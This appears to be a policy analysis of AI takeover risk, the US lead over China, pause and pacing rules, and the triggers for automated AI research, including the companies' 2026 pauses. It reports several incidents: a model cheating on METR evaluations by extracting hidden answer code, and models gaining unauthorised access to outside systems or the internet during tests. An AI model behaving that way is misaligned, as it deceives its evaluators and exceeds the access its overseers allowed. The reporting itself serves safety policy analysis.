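Plan E covers the case where almost nobody makes an effort. Greenblatt estimates that the risk of an AI takeover ranges from 7 percent under Plan A to 75 percent under Plan E. He still concludes that people should mainly work on improving Plans C and D, given how likely he thinks each plan is. The AI Futures Project uses the same labels, and its Plan A is the agreement in *AI 2040*.

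Plan B needs a longer lead than the United States now has. Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* describes a plan in which the government would build a lead of at least a year, develop the most capable AI that people can still control, and then use that lead for automated alignment research. The government would coordinate willing companies and sabotage projects that would not cooperate, including Chinese ones. Marsh warns that China might escalate in response, possibly to war. Gan's model leaves out this risk of using Plan B to gain extra months.

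The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, summarising Greenblatt and Larsen's advice, notes that the nearest rival under Plan C may be another American company. CA23 forecast a lead of less than a month for Anthropic. If a rule bound every American company, domestic rivals would no longer limit the delay, and the time available would be the country's lead over China. For a company only weeks ahead, that could be several times as long.

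A leading company could also decide to exceed its budget through what the roadmap calls "self-immolation". It would stop improving its models, let others overtake it, and put all its resources into safety methods for whoever is ahead by then. This would also show governments that the company takes the danger seriously. But the new leaders might not use the methods, and Greenblatt and Larsen think chief executives would be very unlikely to agree to it.

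### How far ahead the United States is

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the current lead at four to eight months and estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if the frontier halted. MIRI's estimate from November 2025 was shorter, with an American halt gaining around six months. These are all rough judgments, and neither group explains in detail how it reached its figures.

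Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) says American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic thinks the lead could grow to 12 to 24 months by 2028 if the United States stopped chip smuggling, blocked Chinese companies' access to restricted chips abroad, and prevented them from copying American models. A lead that long would be enough for the shorter versions of Plan B.

Anthropic's main evidence is the difference in compute. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that, with tighter restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. These figures support the view that Chinese companies would struggle to keep up on their own, but they do not establish that the lead would reach 12 to 24 months, which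 also depends on how well governments enforce the restrictions and how much progress Chinese researchers make with fewer chips. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restricting its Chinese competitors.

Anthropic wants a longer American lead so that democracies can set the rules for AI, and argues that a close race would discourage safety measures. The effect of the extra months on the risk of catastrophe would depend on whether American companies spent them on safety. A country that always used its lead to get further ahead would gain no extra time for safety research.

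### A follower that copies

Chinese companies have stayed close partly by using American work. Anthropic describes companies creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and train their own models on them, a technique called distillation. They also use American models as tools in their own AI research. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from able to stop a foreign government from stealing their models and algorithms. If American companies develop stronger models more slowly, China has less to copy or steal, so it slows down too.

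The AI Futures Project's two estimates suggest how large this effect could be. If China is six months behind but would take 12 months to catch up with a stationary frontier, it would be making the same progress half as fast as American companies did. Each month of an American halt would then use up half a month of the lead on average. If catching up still took 12 months, each month of a halt would use up a third of a month of a four-month lead, or two thirds of a month of an eight-month lead.

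A short pause may use up more of the lead per month than a long one. American companies would still be serving their existing models when the pause began, and Chinese companies could keep copying those models until they had nearly caught up. Chinese progress would slow most towards the end, when there was little left to copy. A three-month pause could therefore use up close to three months of the lead, even if a year-long pause used up only six months.

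Slowing down avoids some of this loss. Suppose China would advance at half the American pace without copying, and American companies slow to that pace at the start of an 18-month takeoff. Takeoff then lasts 36 months, and China comes no closer in capability. If China did not depend on copying and kept moving at the old American pace, it would close a six-month gap in 12 months, and the American slowdown would have gained only six months by then. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* describes an early slowdown in the first situation as "basically free" and calls the policy "China match". A company that followed it might gain a great deal of time during takeoff without ever formally pausing.

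The slowdown sacrifices no lead only if the alternative is a race in which American secrets keep leaking. If American companies could stop the leaks, they could go at full speed and gain half a month of lead every month, then use all of it to slow down late in takeoff. Slowing down early would give up that opportunity. But improving security takes time, and a company that races in the meantime may let its rival steal much stronger models. The AI Futures Project thinks that limiting the pace of capabilities progress while working as fast as possible on security could leave the United States with a larger lead once AI is superhuman. Early slowing therefore sacrifices the least lead while security is poor but improving.

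In his 80,000 Hours interview, written up by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo says he now favours regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules, partly because slowing the United States also slows China. If China drew close anyway, the United States could speed up again. It could therefore still respond if the estimates were wrong, provided that someone noticed in time.

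### Options for pacing American companies

The AI Futures Project has proposed four ways to use the lead. The simplest is a temporary pause during which all compute would serve customers. The group thinks the government could impose this pause with almost no preparation, as a stopgap until it had better rules.

The group could then require companies to reserve minimum shares of their compute for customers and for safety research. Inspectors would find it hard to tell safety research from work on stronger models, so companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety work, with some exceptions. A company that labeled work on stronger models as safety research would then be paying for research that its competitors could use for free. But publication could also help China, and researchers might avoid testing their company's best methods if publishing the results would reveal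 them. The group would start with a safety share of about 5 percent and raise it once the system worked.

The alternative to minimum shares is to let companies use only older models for AI research, which would save more of the lead for late in takeoff. This rule would slow a fast takeoff more than a gradual one, so people who doubt that AI will greatly speed up AI research would have less reason to object. It would also delay the point at which a misaligned model could influence its successor's training.

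The group prefers a system that limits risk as judged by independent assessors, who would have the same access as employees. The limit might be, for example, a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. The group admits that this is enormously high. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The system would also depend on the assessors' judgment, so companies could put pressure on them, and a government could use the assessments against companies it disliked.

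The choice between these rules determines whether the government knows in advance how much of the lead it will use. In Gan's model, rules on compute shares or older models cause the same delay however productive safety research is, but the level of risk is uncertain. With a limit on risk, the delay is uncertain instead. In Gan's simulation, such a limit uses 12 months of the lead if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

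A rival that needed a year to catch up would overtake the United States in the last two cases. To avoid this, the AI Futures Project would set the limit at the level the United States could achieve alone, and relax it if China sped up. That protects the lead, but the government would allow more risk when safety research was hardest or the race was closest.

### Keeping both a ceiling and a deadline

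Gan asks when a government can promise both to keep the risk below a ceiling and to finish before a rival catches up. In the scenario, the ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The deadline allows each level of capability to arrive at most 12 months late.

Without safety knowledge, a top-expert-dominating AI would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety knowledge S multiplies the hazard by e^(−S), so S must reach at least ln 57, or 4.05, by the end of takeoff. A company that puts all its compute into safety research adds at most 0.236 to S each month, so it needs at least 4.05 ÷ 0.236 = 17.2 months to reach that level.

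Takeoff may last up to 30 months, with 18 at full speed and 12 of delay. If safety research were a times as productive as Gan assumes, with a below 1, the company would need 17.2 ÷ a months, which fits within the limit only if a is at least 0.57. Below that, no rule can satisfy both promises, regardless of when it places the delay.

Even 0.57 may not be enough, because the calculation leaves no compute for building stronger models and omits the step hazard of building them. Gan therefore works out a policy that would succeed if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. The company spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. By then, following that path takes only an eighth of its compute, and the rest goes to safety. At 0.69, the risk of catastrophe over the whole takeoff is 8 percent.

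The policy leaves customers without service for 30 months, a loss Gan puts at 13 percent of what AI services would be worth to them over five years. If the government could be sure that research was as productive as Gan assumes, seven and a half months of all-out research would be enough, and customers would lose about 4 percent.

The result is sensitive to the lead. The table shows what Gan's formulas give for other deadlines under the same ceiling, with productivity expressed as a multiple of the assumed value.

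| Delay the rival allows | Impossible below | Gan's policy works from |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| 8 months | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 12 months | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 36 months | 0.32 | 0.37 |

With only four months of allowable delay, Gan's policy fails even if safety research is as productive as assumed. Twelve months may be too generous for rules that slow development without stopping it, because that is the estimate of how long China would take to catch up if the United States halted. If American companies kept producing stronger models for China to copy, the allowable delay could be closer to the current lead of four to eight months.

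The figures also assume that early knowledge protects fully against later models. If half of that knowledge loses its value during takeoff, Gan's policy needs about 2.2 times the minimum productivity instead of 1.2 times. That leaves a wide range of productivity in which nobody knows whether both promises can be kept.

### When the ceiling has already been broken

At full speed in Gan's scenario, the hazard passes the ceiling in month 13.1, so a company that starts its pause after that has already broken the promise. Stopping halves the hazard at first, but from about month 15 the hazard from the existing model alone is above the ceiling. A company that pauses then would still be breaking the promise at the start of the pause, however productive its research.

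An early pause can also fail if the company does too little safety work afterwards. Suppose it pauses at the start, moves its capability research compute into safety during the pause, and then returns to its usual 5 percent for safety. The pause would have to last 17.2 months to keep the last models below the ceiling (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). If safety research becomes three times as productive during takeoff but half of the early knowledge fades, the pause would have to last 35.5 months. Gan's successful policy avoids this by continuing intensive safety research during development.

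A higher ceiling allows later pauses. In the version where late research is more productive and knowledge fades, a ceiling of 0.50 a month, about ten times as high, allows a year-long pause to start any time before month 17.2.

This is a strong argument against relying on a late pause to stay within the monthly ceiling, but a weaker one against late delay in general. Exceeding the ceiling for a few weeks adds some risk, but much faster research later could more than make up for it. The ceiling is also a poor measure of overall safety, because thirty months spent exactly at it would carry a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than a full-speed takeoff. The policies Gan simulates do far better only because they stay well below the ceiling most of the time.

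### Measuring the lead

Evaluators could measure the current lead by giving the newest American and Chinese models the same private tests and recording how long Chinese models take to reach each American score. They would need access to unreleased models, since a company may use a much stronger model internally than the one it sells. The tests should focus on AI research, because a rival that is close on general knowledge may be much further behind on the skills that speed up takeoff.

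How long China would take to catch up with a halted frontier also depends on how much its progress relies on copying. Restricted releases offer some evidence. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026, which made the model's answers much harder to collect. If Chinese companies took much longer to match models like this than models anyone could use, copying would probably account for much of their usual pace. The comparison would work only while no similar American model was publicly available, and evaluators would have to rule out theft.

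Marsh proposes a register of who owns advanced chips and where they are, which would help governments judge whether Chinese companies had enough compute to continue on their own. The government could also commission regular tests of how easily outsiders can steal American models. If the tests showed that a rival could obtain each new model within weeks, most of the measured lead would be of little use for a late pause, and the case for slowing down while improving security would be much stronger.

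## Recognising that the automation threshold is near

A company that saves its delay for late in takeoff, or a government that plans to pause at the Automated Coder, has to recognise when that point has arrived. Forecast dates are little help because they differ by years. According to a 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, statements from the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic point to full automation of AI research by 2028, while a simple forecast by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has AI doing over 99 percent of the tasks involved by 2032. A plan to delay late therefore needs a trigger, which is a measured result at which the delay begins.

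The main candidate indicators are the length of the tasks AI can finish, the share of AI research that AI leads, the speed-up of research labour, and a sustained doubling of AI progress. By November 2026 all of them pointed to growing automation, but they implied very different levels of it.

### The length of tasks AI can finish

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. On METR's original chart, the horizon of the best models doubled about every four months. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, the horizon would take about 15 months to grow from 5 to 66 hours, so the uncertainty in this one estimate is nearly as long as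 an 18-month takeoff.

The interval is wide because METR needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. A few months later Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, where METR considers its measurements noisy, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

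METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) says that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A time horizon based mainly on coding could therefore pass any threshold while people still had to decide what to research.

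Horizons also look much shorter on real work than on benchmarks. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, AI could complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons projected from benchmarks are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. If horizons on real work also doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would amount to about 20 months of progress, but Naam finds that real-work horizons are growing more slowly. A rule that triggered a pause when AI could do a day's work might take effect years earlier or later, depending on which tasks the evaluators used.

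### The share of research that AI leads

Anthropic reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. These figures use a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI and explained in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any person involved. AI "leads" at AL4, where it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 (close collaboration) or above, and none was at AL5.

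These are Anthropic's own figures, based on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that no standard method exists for such measurements and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Even an accurate share would be a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. If AI did its 26 percent instantly, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The share could also stay below 100 percent long after people had stopped meaningfully supervising the work.

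In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. OpenAI set this goal and judged for itself that it had met it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) describes an outside test in which Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, but they fit METR's finding that models are better at carrying out research than at judging it.

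### The speed-up of research

Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap uses a threefold speed-up of research labour to mark the end of its preparation phase, well before they would pause. Anthropic's safety policy instead has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress as a whole. A given speed-up in labour produces a smaller speed-up in progress, because research also needs chips for experiments.

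The best evidence on both comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In its report of 5 November 2026, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimates that overall, progress on well-defined tasks has become roughly twice as fast, though the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but this estimate is also very uncertain.

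If that is right, AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. If progress rises with the square root of research labour, AI must be roughly tripling that labour, which is Greenblatt and Larsen's threshold. But the same calculation gives a labour multiplier of 1.5 at the low end of METR's range and nearly 7 at the high end, so Anthropic could be some way short of the threshold or far past it. Anthropic's employees estimate that AI makes them about twelve times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence because the estimates come from casual polls and because individual gains do not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

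People also disagree about whether Anthropic has passed its own threshold. In September the company had found no sustained doubling of progress. METR's November estimate was higher than earlier ones partly because it included unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks the report shows that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the findings but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report on where the company stands against its policy. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful.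 McCandlish said it did so because publishing the evidence could show other developers how to go faster.

Sceptics, including the economist Tom Cunningham and Naam, argue that the feedback from AI to AI research is still weak. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR, which had access to internal data, is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it accepts that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. IFP adds that Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, though they would miss unreleased models.

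AI probably speeds up Anthropic's research considerably, at least on work with clear measures of success, but this falls well short of the Automated Coder. METR found that researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, although it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

### Two months late or a year early

Errors of this size matter because three quarters of the hazard in Gan's scenario falls in the last three of its 18 months. The table uses Gan's formulas to show the risk of catastrophe for a company that plans to pause in month 14 but starts early or late. Without a pause, the risk is 75 percent.

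| Pause | Starts in month 2 | Month 14 | Month 16 | Month 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months, research at its usual speed | 41% | 60% | 77% | 90% |
| 3 months, research ten times as fast from month 14 | 66% | 31% | 47% | 62% |

In the first row, the company pauses two months late and ends up slightly worse off than if it had never paused, because pausing stops helping at month 15.9. Pausing a year early would have lowered the risk. But this row assumes that research never becomes more productive, so month 14 was the wrong target.

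The second row is a fairer test of a late pause, since month 14 is a much better date than month 2. A company that starts a year early loses most of the benefit, and the risk is 66 percent instead of 31. Starting only three months late is nearly as bad, at 62 percent. Per month of error, starting late adds about three and a half times as much risk as starting early.

Starting early adds much less risk when the pause is longer. Even in the version of Gan's model in which it is better to wait until month 9, starting a year's pause at once adds only three percentage points to the risk. A government that can enforce a year's pause should therefore lean towards acting early. A company that can pause for three months has a harder choice, because it loses a great deal by pausing before AI can help.

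Current measurements are not precise enough for a company to aim to stop in month 14. In Gan's scenario, AI makes research on the same chips 2.6 times as fast in month 14 as at the start of takeoff, and 4 times as fast in month 16. If evaluators measured this speedup with the same relative error as METR's benchmark estimate, a reading of month 14 could mean anything from month 12 to month 16. To be fairly sure of stopping by month 14, the company would have to act on a reading of about month 11.

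Investigations also take time. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published a week later. An equally long investigation starting in month 15 would produce its report just as takeoff ended. A late trigger would be useful only if evaluators were already inside the company with continuous access to its data.

### Acting before the signal is clear

One response is to pause early, which needs no precise trigger but uses up a company's lead and may let chips accumulate. IFP would instead build the ability to slow down without yet using it. It does not think that automation justifies restrictions at present, and it warns that slowing AI could delay new medicines and economic growth. But it also expects that if serious harm occurred before governments had prepared, public pressure could lead to crude measures such as a ban on data centres. Its near-term proposals have to meet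 five criteria:

- They target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger never appears.
- They do not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- They do not create a regulator that people are likely to misuse.

For example, IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year and the power to place staff inside frontier companies. It also asks companies to publish figures directly relevant to the triggers, including how often people intervene in each type of task, how far internal models are ahead of public ones, and how much compute goes to AI-designed experiments.

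IFP's version of pacing is a rule agreed in advance. CAISI would write guidelines in which it identifies the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks and sets a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, it would move staff and compute from that research to serving customers, to making AI safer, or to strengthening society's defences. IFP thinks people who disagree about the future could agree on such a rule, since anyone who doubts that AI will ever reach the threshold gives up little by accepting the rule.

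IFP does not propose any numbers for its thresholds, so the difficult part remains to be done. Under its plan, crossing a threshold would only lead the government and companies to consider moving resources. In Gan's scenario, two months of deliberation could turn a useful pause into a harmful one.

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Felipe Calero suggests automatic circuit-breakers, which would impose restrictions as soon as a measurement passed a set level. Alternatively, restrictions could tighten on a schedule unless someone overrode them. Calero thinks no single trigger is best for detecting runaway AI research and would combine several, such as the productivity gain from AI, the share of compute that companies use for internal research, and the growth of benchmark scores.

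How a rule combines measurements matters as much as which measurements it uses. Suppose a rule used three signals: progress doubling, AI reliably completing a day's work, and AI doing some research with no person involved. If any one signal were enough, the rule might already have taken effect at Anthropic in November 2026, but if all three were needed, it would not have been close. A rule that needs only one signal will produce more false alarms, which is tolerable if the first restriction is mild and easy to reverse.

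Calero's main proposal is to tighten in stages, based on the idea of a critical window, a range of capability in which preparation is most useful but models are not yet seriously dangerous. The aim is to spend as much time as possible in this window. Nobody knows where it starts, and people may not recognise it even when they are in it. Calero therefore opposes a pause with a fixed date, because if it comes too early, it stops progress at a point where research achieves little and keeps people from learning where the window is.

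His alternative would cap the compute each company may use for research and development, impose a tax that rises as the company approaches the cap, and separately limit the size of single training runs. Governments could adjust all three as evidence arrived, and a company could earn a higher cap by showing that it could manage faster progress safely. By one estimate for a single company, final training runs use only about a tenth of research compute, so a limit on training runs alone would leave most algorithmic research untouched. The cap would be harder to enforce than the limit on training runs, because a company could disguise research as service to customers.

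Calero accepts that a full pause could be better in some conditions, for example if there are no good leading indicators of dangerous capabilities. METR's difficulties suggest that this may already be partly true, so his argument for gradual tightening depends on measurement improving. He also sees political arguments for and against starting early. A weak restriction now could make a stronger one easier to introduce later, but a government with the power to slow AI might use it when another tool would work better.

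If governments can control development for years, tightening restrictions in stages is the best way to handle an uncertain trigger, because governments can correct a mistake in either direction. The tightening has to begin well before the last few months of takeoff, when even a monthly review would be too slow.

### The measurement that would help most

When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it asked whether AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research during the model's development, and whether the finished model would do so now. The newest model's effect matters more for a trigger, because by the time faster research shows up in benchmark scores, the company already has the model that caused it.

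The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one way METR has tried to measure such an effect. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement. AI is cheaper below that budget, and people are cheaper above it. METR applied the measure to a public contest in training a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. Six AI models had horizons between zero and $3,300. Unlike a pass-or-fail test, this measure has no fixed ceiling and includes the cost of failed ideas. But it covers only one task, which is scored automatically, and METR considers its estimate of human costs very uncertain.

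The most useful indicator would be a controlled measurement of how much a company's newest internal model speeds up real research. Each month, evaluators working inside the company would randomly assign similar projects to teams using either that model or one from a year earlier, with equal compute. The projects would include choosing what to study as well as writing code. Outside researchers would judge the results without knowing which model each team had used, and the evaluators would publish the ratio of the two groups' progress even if the company kept its methods secret.

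This would slow the company's progress somewhat, because half of the teams would be working with an old model. The early results would also be noisy, since research projects differ widely. But the trend would be informative even without agreement on the exact threshold. If the newest model's advantage grew each month, the company would have reason to slow down before it knew how far into takeoff it was.

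## Whether a pause can be agreed early or late

Even if everyone could see the automation threshold coming, a worldwide pause would work only if rivals agreed to it and kept to it. Early on, the evidence of danger is weak and the stakes seem distant, so governments see little to gain from a deal. Late in takeoff, the evidence should be much stronger, but a country that breaks the agreement can also gain far more, and faster.

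### The same bargain at two dates

The table shows a simple version of the problem, in which two countries each choose to pause or race. The illustrative numbers are what one country thinks each outcome is worth to it, compared with both racing. Its rival faces the same choice.

| | Early: rival pauses | Early: rival races | Late: rival pauses | Late: rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 1 | −2 | 10 | −40 |
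| Country races | 2 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

At both dates, the countries do better if both pause than if both race. But each would do better still by racing while the other paused, so a promise is not enough. Suppose inspectors have a probability p of catching a violation in time, and that the other country then races too, which wipes out the violator's gain. Neither country has a reason to cheat if:

value of a joint pause ≥ (1 − p) × gain from racing alone

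With these numbers, inspectors need at least a 50 percent chance of catching a violation early in takeoff and at least a 75 percent chance late in takeoff. A late agreement also requires more trust, because a country that pauses while its rival cheats has more to lose. If inspectors catch 90 percent of violations, pausing is the better choice early in takeoff for a country that sees at least a 20 percent chance that its rival will comply. Late in takeoff, that threshold rises to 40 percent.

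The early agreement is therefore easier to keep but harder to start. An early joint pause is worth only 1 to each country, so leaders who expected to lose 2 in growth and political support would not negotiate one. Late in takeoff they would negotiate, but inspectors might be too slow. In Gan's scenario, AI crosses the upper half of the capability range in about three months at full speed. If inspectors needed two months to find and confirm a violation, the violator might already have most of what it wanted.

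The gain from racing alone also depends on whether leaders think they could control the AI they built. Suppose they value winning the race at 60 and losing control of AI at −40, and they put the chance of losing control at 20 percent. Racing alone is then worth 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 40 = 40, the value in the table. If they put the chance at 50 percent, racing alone is worth only 10, the same as a joint pause, and a country that trusts its rival to pause has no reason to cheat, even without inspections. Strong evidence of danger could therefore make a late agreement easier, but only if it persuades leaders that they would lose control themselves. Evidence that AI is powerful, but not that it is hard to control, would make racing more tempting.

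### A rehearsal or a wasted chance

Tom Davidson, who thinks a late pause could do ten times as much good as an early one, has usually assumed that people can pause only a limited number of times. He worries that if a pause today has no visible benefit, people will be less willing to pause again.

One critic asked Davidson why there could be only one pause. The critic argued that an early pause could set a precedent and build institutions that would make a later one easier. It could also make the later pause more productive. AI learns best where data is plentiful or feedback is quick and easy to get, and philosophy and long-term strategy have neither. Without time to correct this, the critic said, AI may become much better at coding and at manipulating people than at the reasoning that people would need to use a late pause well. It might even hinder that reasoning by producing plausible but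 wrong arguments. Davidson accepted that pausing now might make a later pause more likely, though he thought AI had been fairly good at philosophy and long-term strategy so far.

Davidson estimates that a late pause does ten times as much good as an early one. If so, an early pause is harmful overall only if it lowers the chance of a late one by more than 10 percentage points. If it raises that chance by 10 points, its total value doubles. But if an early pause achieves nothing by itself, as Davidson thinks is true of one shortly after GPT-4, even a small loss of political will for a later pause makes it harmful.

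Two past moratoriums give the critic some support. The moratorium on nuclear tests that began in 1958 led to a 1963 treaty banning all but underground tests, and the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research led to lasting guidelines. An early AI pause is more likely to help a later one if it also leaves behind something people can keep using, such as inspections that work.

### The companies' pauses of 2026

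Anthropic used to promise that it would keep the risk from its models at acceptable levels whatever its competitors did, even if that meant pausing. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise, citing "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In the table, this is the fear of pausing while a rival races. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

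Anthropic kept some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. Conditional promises like these can support a joint pause if companies can check on one another. But GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that when Anthropic reaches its threshold for automated research, it promises only to pursue public goals that it says are not hard commitments. So if METR's Ajeya Cotra is right that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold, the February policy does not require it to pause.

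In July, employees of frontier companies published the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which IFP says more than 1,300 people signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". IFP assessed the three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that the option to slow down is a good response. It found empirical support for the first but said the other two rest more on qualitative arguments. Anyone who proposes an early pause has to rely on similar arguments, which helps explain why the signatories asked only for the ability to slow down.

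Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Both companies then paused part of their work, including some reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error.

| Company | What it paused | Trigger | Length and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The July incident, and signs that its new model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking | Two weeks |
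| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning, and some security tests | Incidents during security tests | Several weeks for the training, most of which had resumed by the announcement |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days, ending on 1 October |

The August pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

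These pauses were narrow. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* describes both companies as pausing the parts of their work they could not trust while the rest continued. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving it kept the model from the public but did not in itself stop work on stronger ones.

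The episode shows that companies will sometimes pause without an agreement before AI can automate research, if they have a specific fault to fix. It also suggests that companies become more willing to pause as evidence grows. No leading company paused in response to a 2023 letter with tens of thousands of signatures, but in 2026 two paused within weeks of incidents involving their own models. OpenAI's first pause did not stop it from pausing again a month later, which is mildly reassuring about Davidson's worry.

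But a pause of a few weeks is weak evidence that a company would pause for months. OpenAI resumed in October once it had repaired and tested its security, without waiting for researchers to solve alignment, which could take far longer. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that the length of such efforts would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. Both companies were preparing to go public, and late in takeoff the commercial gain from going ahead would be much larger.

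Rivals could not easily have checked these pauses either. On 14 August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its safeguards. Just over two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. According to a White House official in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had voluntarily told the government about its plan to delay Astra. In October, outside evaluators reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, and the company said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards. But the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

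Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes pacing within a company from pacing across the field, which needs coordination with government. Anthropic wants the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way to pace the whole field "as soon as possible". A company can consistently refuse to promise a pause alone and still want a joint one, since it gains from a joint pause but loses if it pauses while others race. Dario Amodei took the same position in his September essays, which proposed coordinated limits on the pace of progress.

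### Washington and Beijing

The US government has not imposed such limits. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and none of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI. Trump also vowed that day never to "stifle" AI.

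On 25 September the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting incidents. China confirmed both the next day (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump agreed to the channel in September but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

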